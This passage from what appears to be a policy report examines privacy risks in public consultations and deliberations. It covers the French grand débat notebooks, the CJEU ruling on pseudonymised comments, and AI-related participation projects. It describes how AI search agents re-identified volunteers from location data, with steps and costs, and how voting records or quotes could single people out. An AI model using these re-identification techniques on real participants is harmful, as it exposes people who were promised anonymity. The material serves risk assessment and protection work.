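This assumes that each member contributes only one view. If each can contribute up to five and the same guarantee must cover them all, the noise must be five times as large and the threshold rises to 53. A view would then need the support of more than half the assembly to have an even chance of appearing. Other kinds of noise could lower the threshold, but not enough for one person's view to appear reliably, because the guarantee is meant to prevent that. The consultation needs a smaller delta because it has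 more records, but its threshold would still be below 70 supporters, or 0.14% of respondents.

Existing systems are built for even larger numbers. In the non-private version that Liu and colleagues compared with Urania, the average group contained about 150 conversations, so an entire assembly would fit in one group.

Formal guarantees therefore work well for the statistics of a large consultation but poorly for its arguments. If only one respondent notices a legal flaw in a proposal, a private summary would omit that valuable point, so officials would still have to read the original responses.

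At a small assembly, a thresholded summary is most likely to leave out the views of people who disagree with everyone else, and these people may also have the most to fear from being identified. The organiser could publish the summary and privately ask a dissenter whether they want to add a minority statement, in words they have approved. That statement would have no mathematical protection, and the other members would probably recognise its author.

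## Public consultations: archives, releases and a court ruling

Officials who want the arguments from a consultation need the original responses, as do historians, journalists and many participants. The public body that collected the responses has to decide who may read them, in what form and how soon. France has been working on that decision for one consultation since 2019, and has treated typed responses very differently from handwritten ones.

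### The French national debate

In January 2019, after two months of protests by the "yellow vest" movement, the French government opened a national debate on tax, public services, democracy and the environment. According to Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2025), a think tank, people sent in more than two million contributions in under three months, 1.9 million of them through a website. Residents also wrote in notebooks at their town halls. Many called the notebooks *cahiers de doléances*, after the lists of grievances that French communities drew up in 1789.

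In *Pour un traitement ouvert des données collectées lors du « Grand débat »*, the deputy Peu asked the government how it would make the results verifiable. The government replied in April 2019 that anyone could already download the online proposals and the reports of local meetings, under a licence that allows copying, adaptation and commercial use. The files contained no names but gave each contribution an author code and a postcode. A reader could therefore link one person's contributions on several themes and see roughly where that person lived.

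The government kept the notebooks closed, explaining in the same reply to Peu that they sometimes mention incomes, medical conditions and family circumstances. Because the writers had not explicitly agreed to publication, it concluded that data-protection law prevented it from putting the notebooks online. This disappointed people who had expected to read them. In a 2020 question to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy reminded the government that it had promised to put the notebooks online in stages.

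It makes legal sense to separate the two collections by consent, but consent doesn't show how easily a reader could identify someone. A person can describe an illness on a website as easily as in a notebook. Website users knew their answers would be public, so they may have been more careful, but nobody seems to have compared the two collections.

Until 2025, anyone who wanted to read a notebook had to ask the archives for an exemption and justify the request. In an answer to the Assemblée nationale, the government reported about ten requests nationwide, all from people working on journalism. Some researchers worked on the notebooks, but the procedure evidently deterred nearly everyone else.

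### Opening the notebooks before anonymising them

On 11 March 2025, deputies of the Assemblée nationale unanimously adopted the *Résolution relative à la publicisation des doléances du grand débat national* (2025). They described public access to the notebooks as a promise the state had not kept. They asked the government to finish digitising the notebooks, anonymise them in line with the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and put them on an open platform.

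The government opened the original notebooks first. An order of 29 April 2025 allows the archives to show them to anyone who asks, as the government told the deputy Le Gall in *Annulation de la publication des cahiers d'expression libre*. French law normally keeps documents that touch on private life closed for 50 years. The government used what archivists call a general derogation, which FranceArchives (2023) describes as the early opening of a collection.

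| Material | Who may read it | Names removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Online contributions | Anyone, by download | Yes |
| Notebooks until April 2025 | People whose request the archives approved | No |
| Notebooks since April 2025 | Anyone who asks the archives | No |
| Planned online notebooks | Anyone, by web search | Yes, by software, with checks |

Readers can also obtain copies, so anyone who finds a masked name on the website will be able to ask the archives for the unmasked page. The request takes time, though, and a search agent can't yet make it by browsing the web. Masking names online would therefore stop an employer from finding an employee's entry by searching for a name, but it would do much less against someone who already suspects who wrote a particular page.

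The writers' expectations also matter. Someone who writes in a notebook on a town-hall table knows that the next visitor may read it, but has much less reason to expect that a stranger could search it eight years later, along with every other notebook in the country.

Work on the online version was slow. A working group of deputies, senators and local officials met until July 2025, lost its September meeting when the government fell, and resumed in October. DITP's *Mise en ligne des cahiers de doléances du Grand débat national* (2026), a release of 2 April from the government's public-transformation directorate, sets out the resulting plan. Campus Condorcet, a public research institution near Paris, will run the project in four steps:

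1. A model transcribes the scanned handwriting.
2. Software removes personal data automatically.
3. Someone or something checks the result. The release does not specify whether people will do this, or whether they will check every page.
4. The team puts the text on a public website.

The team will first try this on a representative sample. According to the release, the notebooks will be online by 2027, but full-scale processing is also due to start in 2027, which leaves little room for delay. In September 2026, France's Court of Auditors was still urging the government to use the debate material (Jacquot 2026, *Grand débat, conventions, enquêtes*). As of December 2026, there appear to be no published error rates for the transcription or the anonymisation.

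Those rates will matter because so many people contributed. DITP reports more than 200,000 writers, 20,000 notebooks and 17,000 municipalities (16,337 according to the parliamentary resolution). If one writer in ten gave a name, address or telephone number, and the software missed 2% of these people, the website would publish direct identifiers for 400 people. Handwriting could raise the miss rate, since the software may not recognise a name misspelled in transcription.

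Quasi-identifiers are probably the larger problem. On average, only about 12 people wrote in each municipality. About half of France's municipalities have fewer than 500 residents, and in a place that small, a job, an illness and the number of children will often be enough for a neighbour to recognise the writer. The project could leave out the municipality's name, but the deputies also asked for help returning the grievances to the places they came from, which requires keeping the name.

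Checking every contribution by hand is realistic. At two minutes each, 200,000 contributions would take one person about four years of full-time work, or a team of eight about six months. That is a modest amount of work for a national archive, and the reviewers could mark stories that a neighbour would recognise, as well as names.

### Rewriting a quarter of a million answers

Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) have meanwhile built a new collection from the online contributions, described in *The GDN-CC Dataset*. Each online questionnaire ended with an open question asking whether people had anything to add, and the researchers started with 355,000 answers to it. They removed duplicates and kept answers of 30 to 600 characters, which left about 240,000.

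Their method, called corpus clarification, has three steps. A model first divides an answer into units that each deal with one topic. It then labels the parts of each unit as a statement, a proposed solution or a premise (a reason or example that supports a statement or solution). Finally, it rewrites each unit to make sense without the rest of the answer and to match a style shared by the whole collection.

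In an invented example, a resident writes: "Taxes again!! My mum's 84 an the bus stopped, shes stuck. bring it back and make the big firms pay". Clarification might produce two units, "The bus service should return because elderly people can no longer get around" and "Large companies should pay more tax".

The researchers wanted later analysis to treat all citizens alike, since how clearly people write is related to their social position. They also wanted simple, inspectable software to be able to sort the answers. Five annotators with a background in political science corrected language models' rewrites of 1,231 answers by hand. The team then fine-tuned small, locally run models on the corrected versions and used them to process the other answers, which produced just over 300,000 units.

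The first rewrites often added arguments that people had not made. Of 100 rewrites that the annotators had needed to correct, 72% contained an added analysis or conclusion, even though the instructions forbade additions. Fine-tuning reduced this problem. In a manual check of 100 rewrites by the best small model, only 2% had it, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1. But 12% of the small model's rewrites misunderstood the writer or, more often, oversimplified. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 6,000 units would contain invented reasoning and 36,000 would misrepresent or oversimplify what someone wrote, though a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

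Removing a writer's style from the text could protect people if only the rewritten version were available. Aggazzotti and colleagues paraphrased telephone transcripts and reduced the performance of a style-based attack to around chance. Splitting answers into units could also help, because a job mentioned in one unit would no longer appear with an illness mentioned in another.

In practice the collection protects almost nobody, because the originals are still online. An attacker could search the 355,000 public answers for the one closest in meaning to a rewritten unit, and recover the writer's own words and the rest of the answer. Even without the originals, the last step can add a revealing detail from elsewhere in the answer to the unit, because it is meant to supply missing context.

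Lequeu and colleagues don't present clarification as a privacy measure. They ensured anonymity in the 1,231 answers that people annotated. They did not check the large collection for identifying information, relying instead on the government's statement that it had anonymised the source. They note that all participants knew their answers would be public. The risk per answer is probably low, because more than half of the labelled segments are proposals, and a demand to restore a tax doesn't identify anyone. Premises, where a personal story is most likely to appear, make up only 12% of the segments, though that is still 62,000.

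Organisers of other French consultations face the same choice. The Assemblée nationale publishes the answers to its consultations as open data, including one on changing the clocks that drew more than two million responses. In slides for a parliamentary hackathon in July 2026, Poli (2026) suggested using AI to correct the spelling of open answers and to anonymise them. Correcting the spelling would also remove clues to the writer's identity, if the Assemblée stopped publishing the uncorrected text. The personal stories in the answers may be harder to deal with. franceinfo's *Des lycéens nous racontent leur vie avec beaucoup de détails* takes its title from a remark that school pupils were describing their lives in great detail on a consultation platform.

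### How interview archives control access

The French notebooks went from almost closed to open to everyone. Archives that hold research interviews use several levels in between. The UK Data Service has three:

| Level | Who may use the data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | An open licence |
| Safeguarded | Registered users | A licence that forbids attempts to identify anyone, and sometimes the depositor's permission |
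| Controlled | Trained and accredited researchers with an approved project | Work in a secure room or a locked-down remote system, with staff checking results before they leave |

Data in the Finnish archive FSD similarly ranges from what anyone may download to what researchers can use only with the depositor's permission.

A licence deters researchers because they can lose access, funding or a job for breaking it, but an anonymous troll who obtains a leaked copy risks none of these. Ordinary licences also let users keep the text on their own computers, and they could paste it into a chatbot without thinking of this as disclosure. Archives that lend out transcripts now need to specify which AI tools users may run on them.

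A secure room protects much better against search agents, because its computers have no open internet connection and users can't take the transcript away. Someone could still remember a story about a lorry hitting a bus driver's house and look it up that evening. Accreditation and penalties reduce that risk but don't eliminate it. A visitor could identify people only one at a time this way, whereas an attacker with a downloaded file can process every transcript in a day.

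Strict control reduces use, as the ten or so French requests show. It also favours professional researchers over the residents whose words the archive holds. An archive can reduce both problems by offering a generalised transcript for download and the full one in the secure room.

Embargoes, which keep a collection closed for a fixed period, reduce the harm from identification more reliably than they prevent it. After 20 years, a speaker may have left the employer they criticised, but the news report that identifies them may still be online, and search tools will have improved.

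Archives also ask researchers to get consent for reuse at the time of the interview, separately from consent to take part. A participant can then join a study but refuse to have the transcript archived, or allow archiving only under controlled access. France did not do this in its town halls, and by the time the question arose, nobody could realistically contact 200,000 people, some of whom had left no address.

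### The comments that went to Deloitte

Consent and notice were also central to the most important recent European ruling on consultation responses. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, handled the collapse of Banco Popular Español. It then had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation, and asked them to comment on its preliminary decision.

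The SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the bank's collapse. According to Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal*, the SRB first removed directly identifying data and tagged each comment with an alphanumeric code. The SRB kept the key that linked the codes to people, and Deloitte never received it. This is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes that someone can still reverse. An assembly organiser who numbers the speakers and keeps the list of names does the same.

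Several commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The SRB challenged the EDPS in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and largely won. The court held that the EDPS should have asked whether Deloitte could identify anyone from the comments.

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU set this judgment aside and sent the case back. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), sets out three holdings that each affect organisers of deliberations.

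The first is about opinions. Information is personal data only if it relates to a person and that person is identifiable. The General Court had wanted the EDPS to examine the content, purpose and effects of the comments before deciding that they related to their authors. The Court of Justice held that this was unnecessary, because an opinion expresses a person's thinking and so is closely linked to that person. On this reasoning, everything a member says in support of a view at an assembly relates to that member, even if it contains no biographical detail. It is then personal data if someone can identify the member.

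The second holding is that whether pseudonymised data are personal data can depend on who has them. The same comment can be personal data for the SRB, which has the key, but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to find out who wrote it.

The third limits what organisations can gain from the second. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the organisation collects it, so a court must judge that duty from the organisation's position. The SRB could identify the authors, so it had to inform them, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

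An organiser who sends numbered transcripts to a university or an AI company should therefore tell members about that recipient when they sign up. The privacy notice must include the recipient even if it will see numbers instead of names.

The second holding is harder to apply to free text, because the text can itself identify the speaker. The argument before the courts was mostly about the key, since without it Deloitte had only codes and comments. But if the organiser sends out the statement by Maureen, the invented bus driver, under the label "participant 14", the recipient can look up the lorry without seeing the membership list. The same file may therefore be personal data for a recipient with a search agent, though it would not have been for a recipient in 2017.

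### Two legal tests of anonymity

Under Recital 26 of the EU's GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", so data can count as anonymous even if re-identification remains possible. The assessment must consider other people's means as well as the organiser's. It must also take account of objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available when the data is processed, and technological developments.

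The Court of Justice explained the phrase in an earlier case, Breyer, which Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* describes as an example of the same context-driven approach. Means are not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits identification, or if identifying someone would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant.

In the UK Information Commissioner's Office's version of the test, an organisation imagines or hires a "motivated intruder" who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who might know more. They have no specialist skills such as hacking, and do not commit burglary.

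This test is useful for transcripts because it focuses on what a determined person could do with public sources. But it leaves out neighbours and colleagues, who are the attackers that matter most in a municipality of 500 people. The organiser has to consider them separately, as the regulator also advises.

### What cheap agents change

Search agents affect the effort that re-identification takes, which both tests consider. The clearest measurement of cost comes from location data. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland who agreed to the use of their home and work addresses. They then generated three weeks of artificial phone location data around each pair of addresses, with realistic errors and some invented leisure trips.

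A team of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to name each volunteer. They inferred from the times of day which location was home and which was work, found the addresses, and checked in an official register whether the home was a house or a block of flats. After these steps, they looked for residents in directories, company websites and social media. The system stopped if the evidence at any step was too weak.

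The researchers had searched the web by hand and judged 25 of the 43 volunteers fully identifiable. The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, and so found 72% of the identifiable volunteers. With so few names, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 74% to nearly 100%. The agents missed seven identifiable volunteers. They had found the right name for two of these but rejected it for lack of evidence, and had identified the right household for two others.

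Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, with no human involvement. An attacker running four attempts at a time could process an assembly of 100 members in about seven hours for $224. Processing all 200,000 writers in the French notebooks would cost about $450,000. That is too much for a curious individual, but an attacker interested in a single writer would spend only about $2.24.

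For transcripts, the cost is more informative than the success rate. Home and work addresses are unusually easy to search for, and 19 of the volunteers were in a public residential register. The 72% also excludes people whom the researchers themselves could not find, and the rate among all 43 volunteers was 42%. Someone at an assembly who mentions their street and employer provides much the same two clues, but most people speak less precisely. The Anthropic interviews that Li attacked are closer to a deliberation in this respect, and each attempt cost even less, at under half a dollar.

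Thees and colleagues conclude that agents strengthen the case for treating re-identification as reasonably likely under Recital 26. They recommend using methods with formal guarantees rather than assuming that nobody will make the effort. Their conclusion about likelihood is persuasive for transcripts with distinctive stories, because an organiser can no longer assume that identification would take an expert several days. A 2007 attempt to name drivers from their location data succeeded for only about 5% of 172 people, which the researchers attribute partly to the directories and mapping tools of the time.

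The experiment doesn't settle the legal question. The researchers didn't measure how long a person would take, ran each case only once, and used Swiss registers that have no equivalent in some countries. The legal test also depends on what someone is likely to do, so motive matters. Few people would spend even $2 to identify someone who wanted a bus route restored, but many more might pay to identify someone who accused a local employer of misconduct.

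Agents also mostly don't affect the part of the test that concerns rules. In the UK, re-identifying de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it has been a crime since 2018, with exceptions for purposes such as testing. A contract can similarly bar a university or consultancy that receives transcripts from re-identifying people. These bans are credible when the organiser knows who the recipients are. If anyone can download the file, the organiser will rarely learn who broke the rule, which is a good reason to prefer controlled access over open release.

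An organiser could carry out an intruder test by running a search agent on each transcript before release, which would cost less than hiring a consultant for a day. However, the search company might see unprotected text, as with AURA, and even if the test identified no one, a later attack could still succeed on copies that people had already downloaded.

### Attempts to change the European definition

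The best-known EU guidance on anonymisation is a 2014 opinion by national regulators. Its three tests are whether a reader of a dataset can single out one person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person. A transcript with numbered speakers almost inevitably fails, because the numbers link each speaker's turns. The opinion also treats data as personal for a recipient as long as the sender keeps the identifiable originals, which is difficult to reconcile with the 2025 ruling. In December 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, sought views on new guidelines that would take the ruling into account.

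In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further by adding the holder's perspective to the GDPR itself, in a new paragraph in the definition of personal data. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if somebody else did. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

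In February 2026 two regulators, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, which in their view would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and depart from the Court's case law. LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* (2026) reports that they also opposed letting the Commission decide the question for pseudonymised data.

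Member states moved in the same direction. That month, the Council's presidency circulated a draft that removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). France and Poland welcomed the deletion, though Poland remained open to another solution, according to their comments in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). The same document includes a suggestion to pair a revised definition with a ban on re-identification, modelled on the EU's rules for health data.

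The next compromise text, of 21 May, again left out the definition (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). On 1 July, the member of the European Parliament drafting its position also opposed any change to the definition and criticised governments for failing to agree on the package (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). The Commission's version therefore looks unlikely to become law.

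The proposal's failure would matter most to contractors. Under the proposal, a company that sorted numbered responses could have argued more easily that the GDPR didn't apply to it. An organiser who publishes transcripts on the open web would have gained little, because some readers would be able to identify the speakers.

### Public records in the United States

American organisers often start from the opposite presumption. When a federal agency proposes a regulation, it invites written comments and generally posts them online, along with any name and personal details the writer included. People can usually comment anonymously, and agencies warn them not to include information they want to keep private. The comments are part of the record courts use to review the agency's decision, and readers may want to know whether a comment came from a resident or a lobbyist.

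The same presumption applies to files that an agency hasn't published. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request them, and the agency has to release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers disclosures that would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Applying it requires weighing the individual's privacy against the public's interest in seeing how the government works. States have their own laws, with different exemptions.

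A legal note from the French archives service, published in *Grand débat national Cahiers citoyens et contributions citoyennes* on the access-to-information site Ma Dada, classes the notebooks as administrative documents and public archives, so French citizens also had a right of access in principle. But the notebooks stayed closed on privacy grounds until the government acted, whereas an American agency would have had to justify keeping them closed.

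For an American assembly, the protection may depend on which institution holds the file. Research groups at MIT, a private university, and Oregon State University, a public one, hold the raw recordings and transcripts from Deschutes. State public-records laws don't normally apply to a private university's files, but a journalist or an opponent of the assembly could ask Oregon State for its copy. Oregon's law conditionally exempts some personal information, information submitted in confidence and unpublished university research. The confidentiality exemption, for example, applies only if the public body promised in good faith not to disclose the information and disclosure would harm the public interest. An organiser should find out which exemption would cover the transcripts before telling members that their small-group discussions will stay private.

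## How public deliberations about AI handle participants' words

Whether participants' words stay private depends on what a project records as well as on who holds the records. Projects that ask the public about AI collect very different material, from checkbox answers to long interviews about people's lives.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, invited about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes training a version of Claude using the most widely supported rules. CIP now runs Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people around the world answer questions about AI every other month on the platform Remesh. In France, the participation company Make.org asked the public in 2025 how AI could improve people's lives while limiting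 the risks, and published the results as *Dialogue national IA*.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews that a version of Claude held with the company's users in December 2025. Around the same time, Anthropic (2026) surveyed Americans for its Anthropic Public Record, but used only closed questions.

| Project | Who took part | What they contributed | What software did with it | What the organisers released | What they said about use or privacy |
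|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | 1,127 short statements and 38,252 votes | Polis grouped people who voted alike, and the chosen rules trained a model | Anonymised statements and votes | Participants' input would help set a chatbot's rules |
| Global Dialogues | About 7,500 people over seven rounds | Survey answers, written answers and votes | Remesh predicts missing votes, partly with language models | A dataset that anyone can download | CIP publicly commits to open data |
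| Dialogue national IA | 33,922 people | 1,025 proposals and 102,236 votes | The results report names no model | Ideas grouped by theme, with average votes | The results report contains no privacy terms |
| What 81,000 people want from AI | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | One-to-one interviews | Claude asked the questions, sorted the answers and picked out quotes | Percentages, and quotes usually labelled with a job and country | Anthropic might publish responses without personally identifying information |
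| Anthropic Public Record | 51,993 Americans | Choices from fixed lists | The results page names no model | Percentages | The results page contains no privacy terms |

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to re-identify participants in any of these five projects, so their risks can only be inferred from the projects' formats and from attacks on other data.

The survey gives an attacker the least information for identifying participants. Its answers contain no stories or speaking style, and even the smallest state sample, Alaska's, had 232 people. But a survey with fixed answers can't reveal arguments its designers hadn't thought of, and hearing such arguments is a large part of the reason for holding a deliberation.

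### Short statements and long voting records

Most of the statements in *Collective Constitutional AI* are rules that thousands of people could have written, such as one that an AI should not lie. Moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals. They also reworded some of the rest for clarity, which would have removed a little of the writers' style.

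Huang and colleagues identified participants only by a random ID, and chose not to analyse the results by demographic group, partly because of the privacy risk. They say they didn't collect names, but their site had an optional feedback form with fields for first name, last name and email address, so their claim can be true only of the voting itself. An organiser who makes the same promise should check every form on the site and find out what the recruitment company keeps.

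Voting records are a larger risk than the statements. Goldberg and colleagues reproduce a Polis screen that attributes each statement to "Anonymous". But Polis's standard data export gives every statement an author number and lists each participant's votes under the same kind of number. If a public release keeps these numbers, a reader can collect everything one person wrote.

Suppose that participant 412 in an invented consultation submits three statements:

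- "AI should never replace the night nurse's final check."
- "AI should work properly in Welsh."
- "Hospitals must tell staff when an AI system has made a mistake."

Many people could have written any one of these statements, but together they suggest that the author is a Welsh-speaking nurse who works nights, perhaps in a hospital where an AI system went wrong. A colleague who recognises the nurse can then look up how participant 412 voted on everything else, including statements about hospital managers or trade unions.

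Votes can also identify someone who wrote nothing. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* voted on an average of 34 statements. If each person had voted on a random 34 of the final 275, the chance that a given person voted on a given statement would be about 12%. Suppose one participant shows a friend five of their votes. The chance that another participant voted on all five of those statements is 0.124⁵, or about 1 in 35,000. On average, only 0.03 of the other 1,001 participants would have done so, even before checking whether they voted the same way. The friend could almost certainly use the five votes to find the participant's row in the data and see their other 29 votes.

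Polis doesn't show statements entirely at random, so some combinations will be more common than estimated. Still, the estimate is consistent with the results of attacks on Netflix ratings, in which eight slightly altered ratings were nearly always enough to find the right user.

Votes against the majority reveal the most about who cast them. On the median statement, votes split about seven to one, excluding passes. A vote with the majority provides only 0.2 bits of information, while a vote against it provides three. An attacker who knows that someone publicly opposes several popular rules could look for the few rows that share those opinions. Someone who agrees with nearly everyone is much harder to pick out.

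The French dialogue exposes participants less, because at most 3% of them wrote a proposal and the average participant cast three votes. Make.org's report also groups similar proposals into themes, though it prints some individual proposals as examples. One of the most popular themes, with average support of 81%, was protecting personal data and intellectual property, including by anonymising data about people's private lives.

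Individual voting records from consultations of this kind can still be published. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) released votes from four consultations with almost 90,000 participants and a million votes, about 11 per participant. Researchers need each participant's votes to see which groups of people agree. If they only need to know how popular each proposal was, an organiser can publish totals and keep individual votes private.

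### Votes that nobody cast

Participants in a large consultation see only a small share of the proposals, so most possible votes are missing. Some platforms predict how each person would have voted on the rest. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Remesh does this by combining language models with patterns in the votes.

These predictions can misrepresent a whole group. In a small example from Lequeu and colleagues, software predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly, yet a proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40%. They also point out that prediction attributes preferences to people who never expressed them.

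Exposing predicted votes could harm an identified participant more than exposing real ones. If a participant cast 34 of 275 possible votes and software predicted the other 241 with 75% accuracy, about 60 of the predictions would be wrong. A neighbour reading the completed table might hold the participant responsible for all 275 votes. Organisers should therefore clearly mark any predicted votes they release about individuals, and they have little reason to release them at all.

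An attacker could also have a model read a campaigner's public posts, predict how that person would vote on each statement, and look for the closest row of votes. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would probably work best on people with unusual, well-documented opinions, such as many people who campaign about AI.

### Written answers from around the world

Global Dialogues collects more from each participant than Polis does. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes sessions on Remesh, in which a moderator sends everyone an open question and each person answers in their own words. Participants then vote on whether they agree with other people's answers, or choose between two of them. A session usually has about ten such questions and takes between 15 minutes and an hour.

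If ten written answers appear under one participant number, a reader can combine their details, as with an assembly transcript. Each answer may be short, which would make its writer harder to identify by style, but the combined text could be long enough to try.

Demographic data further narrow down who a participant could be. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) analyses seven rounds by country, gender, age, religion, and urban or rural residence. The third round had 971 participants from 63 countries, an average of about 15 per country, so in many countries some combination of gender, age group and religion must match only one participant.

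A row might describe the only Buddhist woman over 60 from a particular country who took part, but a stranger with no list of participants could not identify her from the row alone, because the country may have a million others like her. The risk comes mainly from people who know that she took part, such as a relative who saw her do it. They could find her row from her demographic details alone and read all her answers.

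The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) promised in *Global Dialogues Challenge* that the dataset "will always be open-source", and its *How the World Lives with AI* links to a public copy on the code-sharing site GitHub. CIP had also put a dataset on Hugging Face by December 2024. Open data lets outsiders check CIP's claims about what the world thinks, which matters because CIP wants to influence AI companies. But CIP can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so it has to find answers that could reveal who gave them before it publishes the data.

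AI companies and governments can also submit questions, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. Someone who criticises a company may therefore be answering that company's own question. Participants should know this before they answer, even if the company receives the same files as everyone else.

### Interviews conducted by a model

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* could link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific works because Anthropic had published full transcripts from its earlier study of 1,250 interviews. For its larger study of 80,508 interviews, Anthropic appears to have released only percentages and selected quotes.

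Anthropic told users beforehand that it would use their responses for research and might publish them with personally identifying information removed. It de-identified all the responses before a small research team analysed them, and staff checked the selected quotes again by hand. They replaced some diagnoses with general descriptions in square brackets.

Some quotes are still quite personal. They describe illnesses, bereavements and career changes, and usually appear next to the speaker's occupation and country. The website also lets readers filter quotes by region and by what people hope for or fear.

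Knowing a participant's job and country narrows down who they could be much more in some places than in others. About 23,000 interviews came from North America and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, which has nearly 50 countries, so the average there was around 40 per country, and probably far fewer in the smallest. A colleague who knows that someone took part could recognise their quote from a single unusual detail, while a stranger would have to search the whole country, as with the rows in Global Dialogues.

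Publishing only quotes normally stops readers from combining details from different parts of an interview. Anthropic sometimes weakened this protection by using the same quote twice at different lengths. Readers can tell from the shared sentences that both versions come from one person, and can then combine the details in each. Software could easily check for such overlaps before publication.

Anthropic holds much more than it publishes. Under the terms for these sessions, it can keep the interviews for up to five years and use them to improve its models. Staff who read responses directly don't see the user's ID, such as an email address. But the terms also allow anonymised analysis of responses together with account information, so Anthropic must still be able to connect an interview to an account.

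If a user had switched on Claude's memory feature, the interviewer could also draw on earlier conversations. A question about the user's hopes for AI might then mention a health problem the user had told Claude about weeks before. The user could decline to discuss the problem, but the interview would already include the question that mentioned it.

For sessions after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may share responses with selected outside researchers and journalists, subject to the choices people make during the session. It may also analyse one person's answers across several studies to see how their views change. This research would be valuable, but it creates the kind of long record under one label that makes assembly transcripts risky. Under the supplemental privacy policy, Anthropic may share "Study Participation Data", which includes account data as well as responses, so participants would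 need to know which parts a journalist could receive.

Other interview projects keep less of the conversation. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes one, Democratic Fine-Tuning, in which a chatbot talks to each participant and condenses the conversation into a few values that seem important to them. Lazar and Manuali note that this loses a great deal of information. If the organiser deleted the original conversation or kept it private, condensing it would also remove most of what a search agent could use to identify the participant.

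### Recorded group discussion

None of the five projects in the table published recordings of people talking to each other. Stanford University ran forums with Meta in which people discussed AI chatbots in small video groups, but no transcripts appear to be public.

Conversations on other subjects show how much transcripts of public deliberations about AI would contain. The *Fora* collection has 262 facilitated conversations about education, elections, public health and similar issues. They contain 39,911 speaker turns, about 152 per conversation. The organisers invited participants to speak mainly from personal experience.

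A group discussion about AI would offer more ways to re-identify participants than any of the five projects, partly because the other people in the room would know who said what.

| Format | Stories that others could recognise | Speaking or writing style | Voting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short statements with votes | Few, unless a release links one person's statements | Very little text | The main risk if individual rows are public |
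| Written answers with votes | Some, spread over several answers | Possibly enough text if one number links the answers | A substantial risk if individual rows are public |
| One-to-one interview | Many in a full transcript, fewer in quotes | Enough text in a full transcript | None |
| Recorded group discussion | Many, and other members also know the speaker | Plenty of text over several sessions | Depends on whether the organiser links votes to speakers |

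These ratings are inferred from experiments on other interviews, telephone calls and film ratings. Memorisation is a smaller concern for all four formats unless an organiser fine-tunes a small model on the text.

### Specialists and insiders

Most people who take part in a project open to the general public are hard to recognise. Projects on AI policy also attract specialists, who are easier to identify. The United Nations received 1,532 written submissions from organisations and individuals before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Many people who write about AI policy also publish papers or posts under their own names, so a model might recognise their prose in an unsigned submission, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it identified who had written anonymous conference reviews.

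Specialists also come from a small pool. Suppose 2,000 people worldwide test AI models for dangerous abilities, and one of them makes two remarks in a discussion, each true of one person in 50. If the remarks are independent, on average fewer than one other tester would match both. In a country of 60 million people, the same two remarks would leave about 24,000 candidates. The attacker must first learn that the speaker tests AI models, but speakers will often say so in a discussion of AI policy.

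Employees of AI companies face an additional problem because their employer can search records that nobody else can. For example, an unnamed participant might say that a company shortened a pre-launch safety test from three weeks to four days. A search agent might find nothing about this online, but the employer would know at once which launch it was and could check which eight people had seen the schedule. The employer would recognise the story even with the company's name removed. Generalising it to "testing is sometimes rushed" would protect the speaker but leave policymakers with almost no evidence.

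An organiser should discuss the risk of re-identification with insiders before they speak. Some may prefer to give evidence through a lawyer or a regulator, which may give them legal protection. Others could limit themselves to describing practices that many employees know about.

Participants who only dislike AI companies have less to fear, because there are so many of them. In the Public Record survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In the interviews with Claude users, nearly 15%, or about 11,800 people, raised concerns about governance. A company would gain little by identifying someone who holds such a common opinion. It would have more reason to look for someone who had evidence of misconduct or was organising opposition to the company.

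### Pressure on people whose names were known

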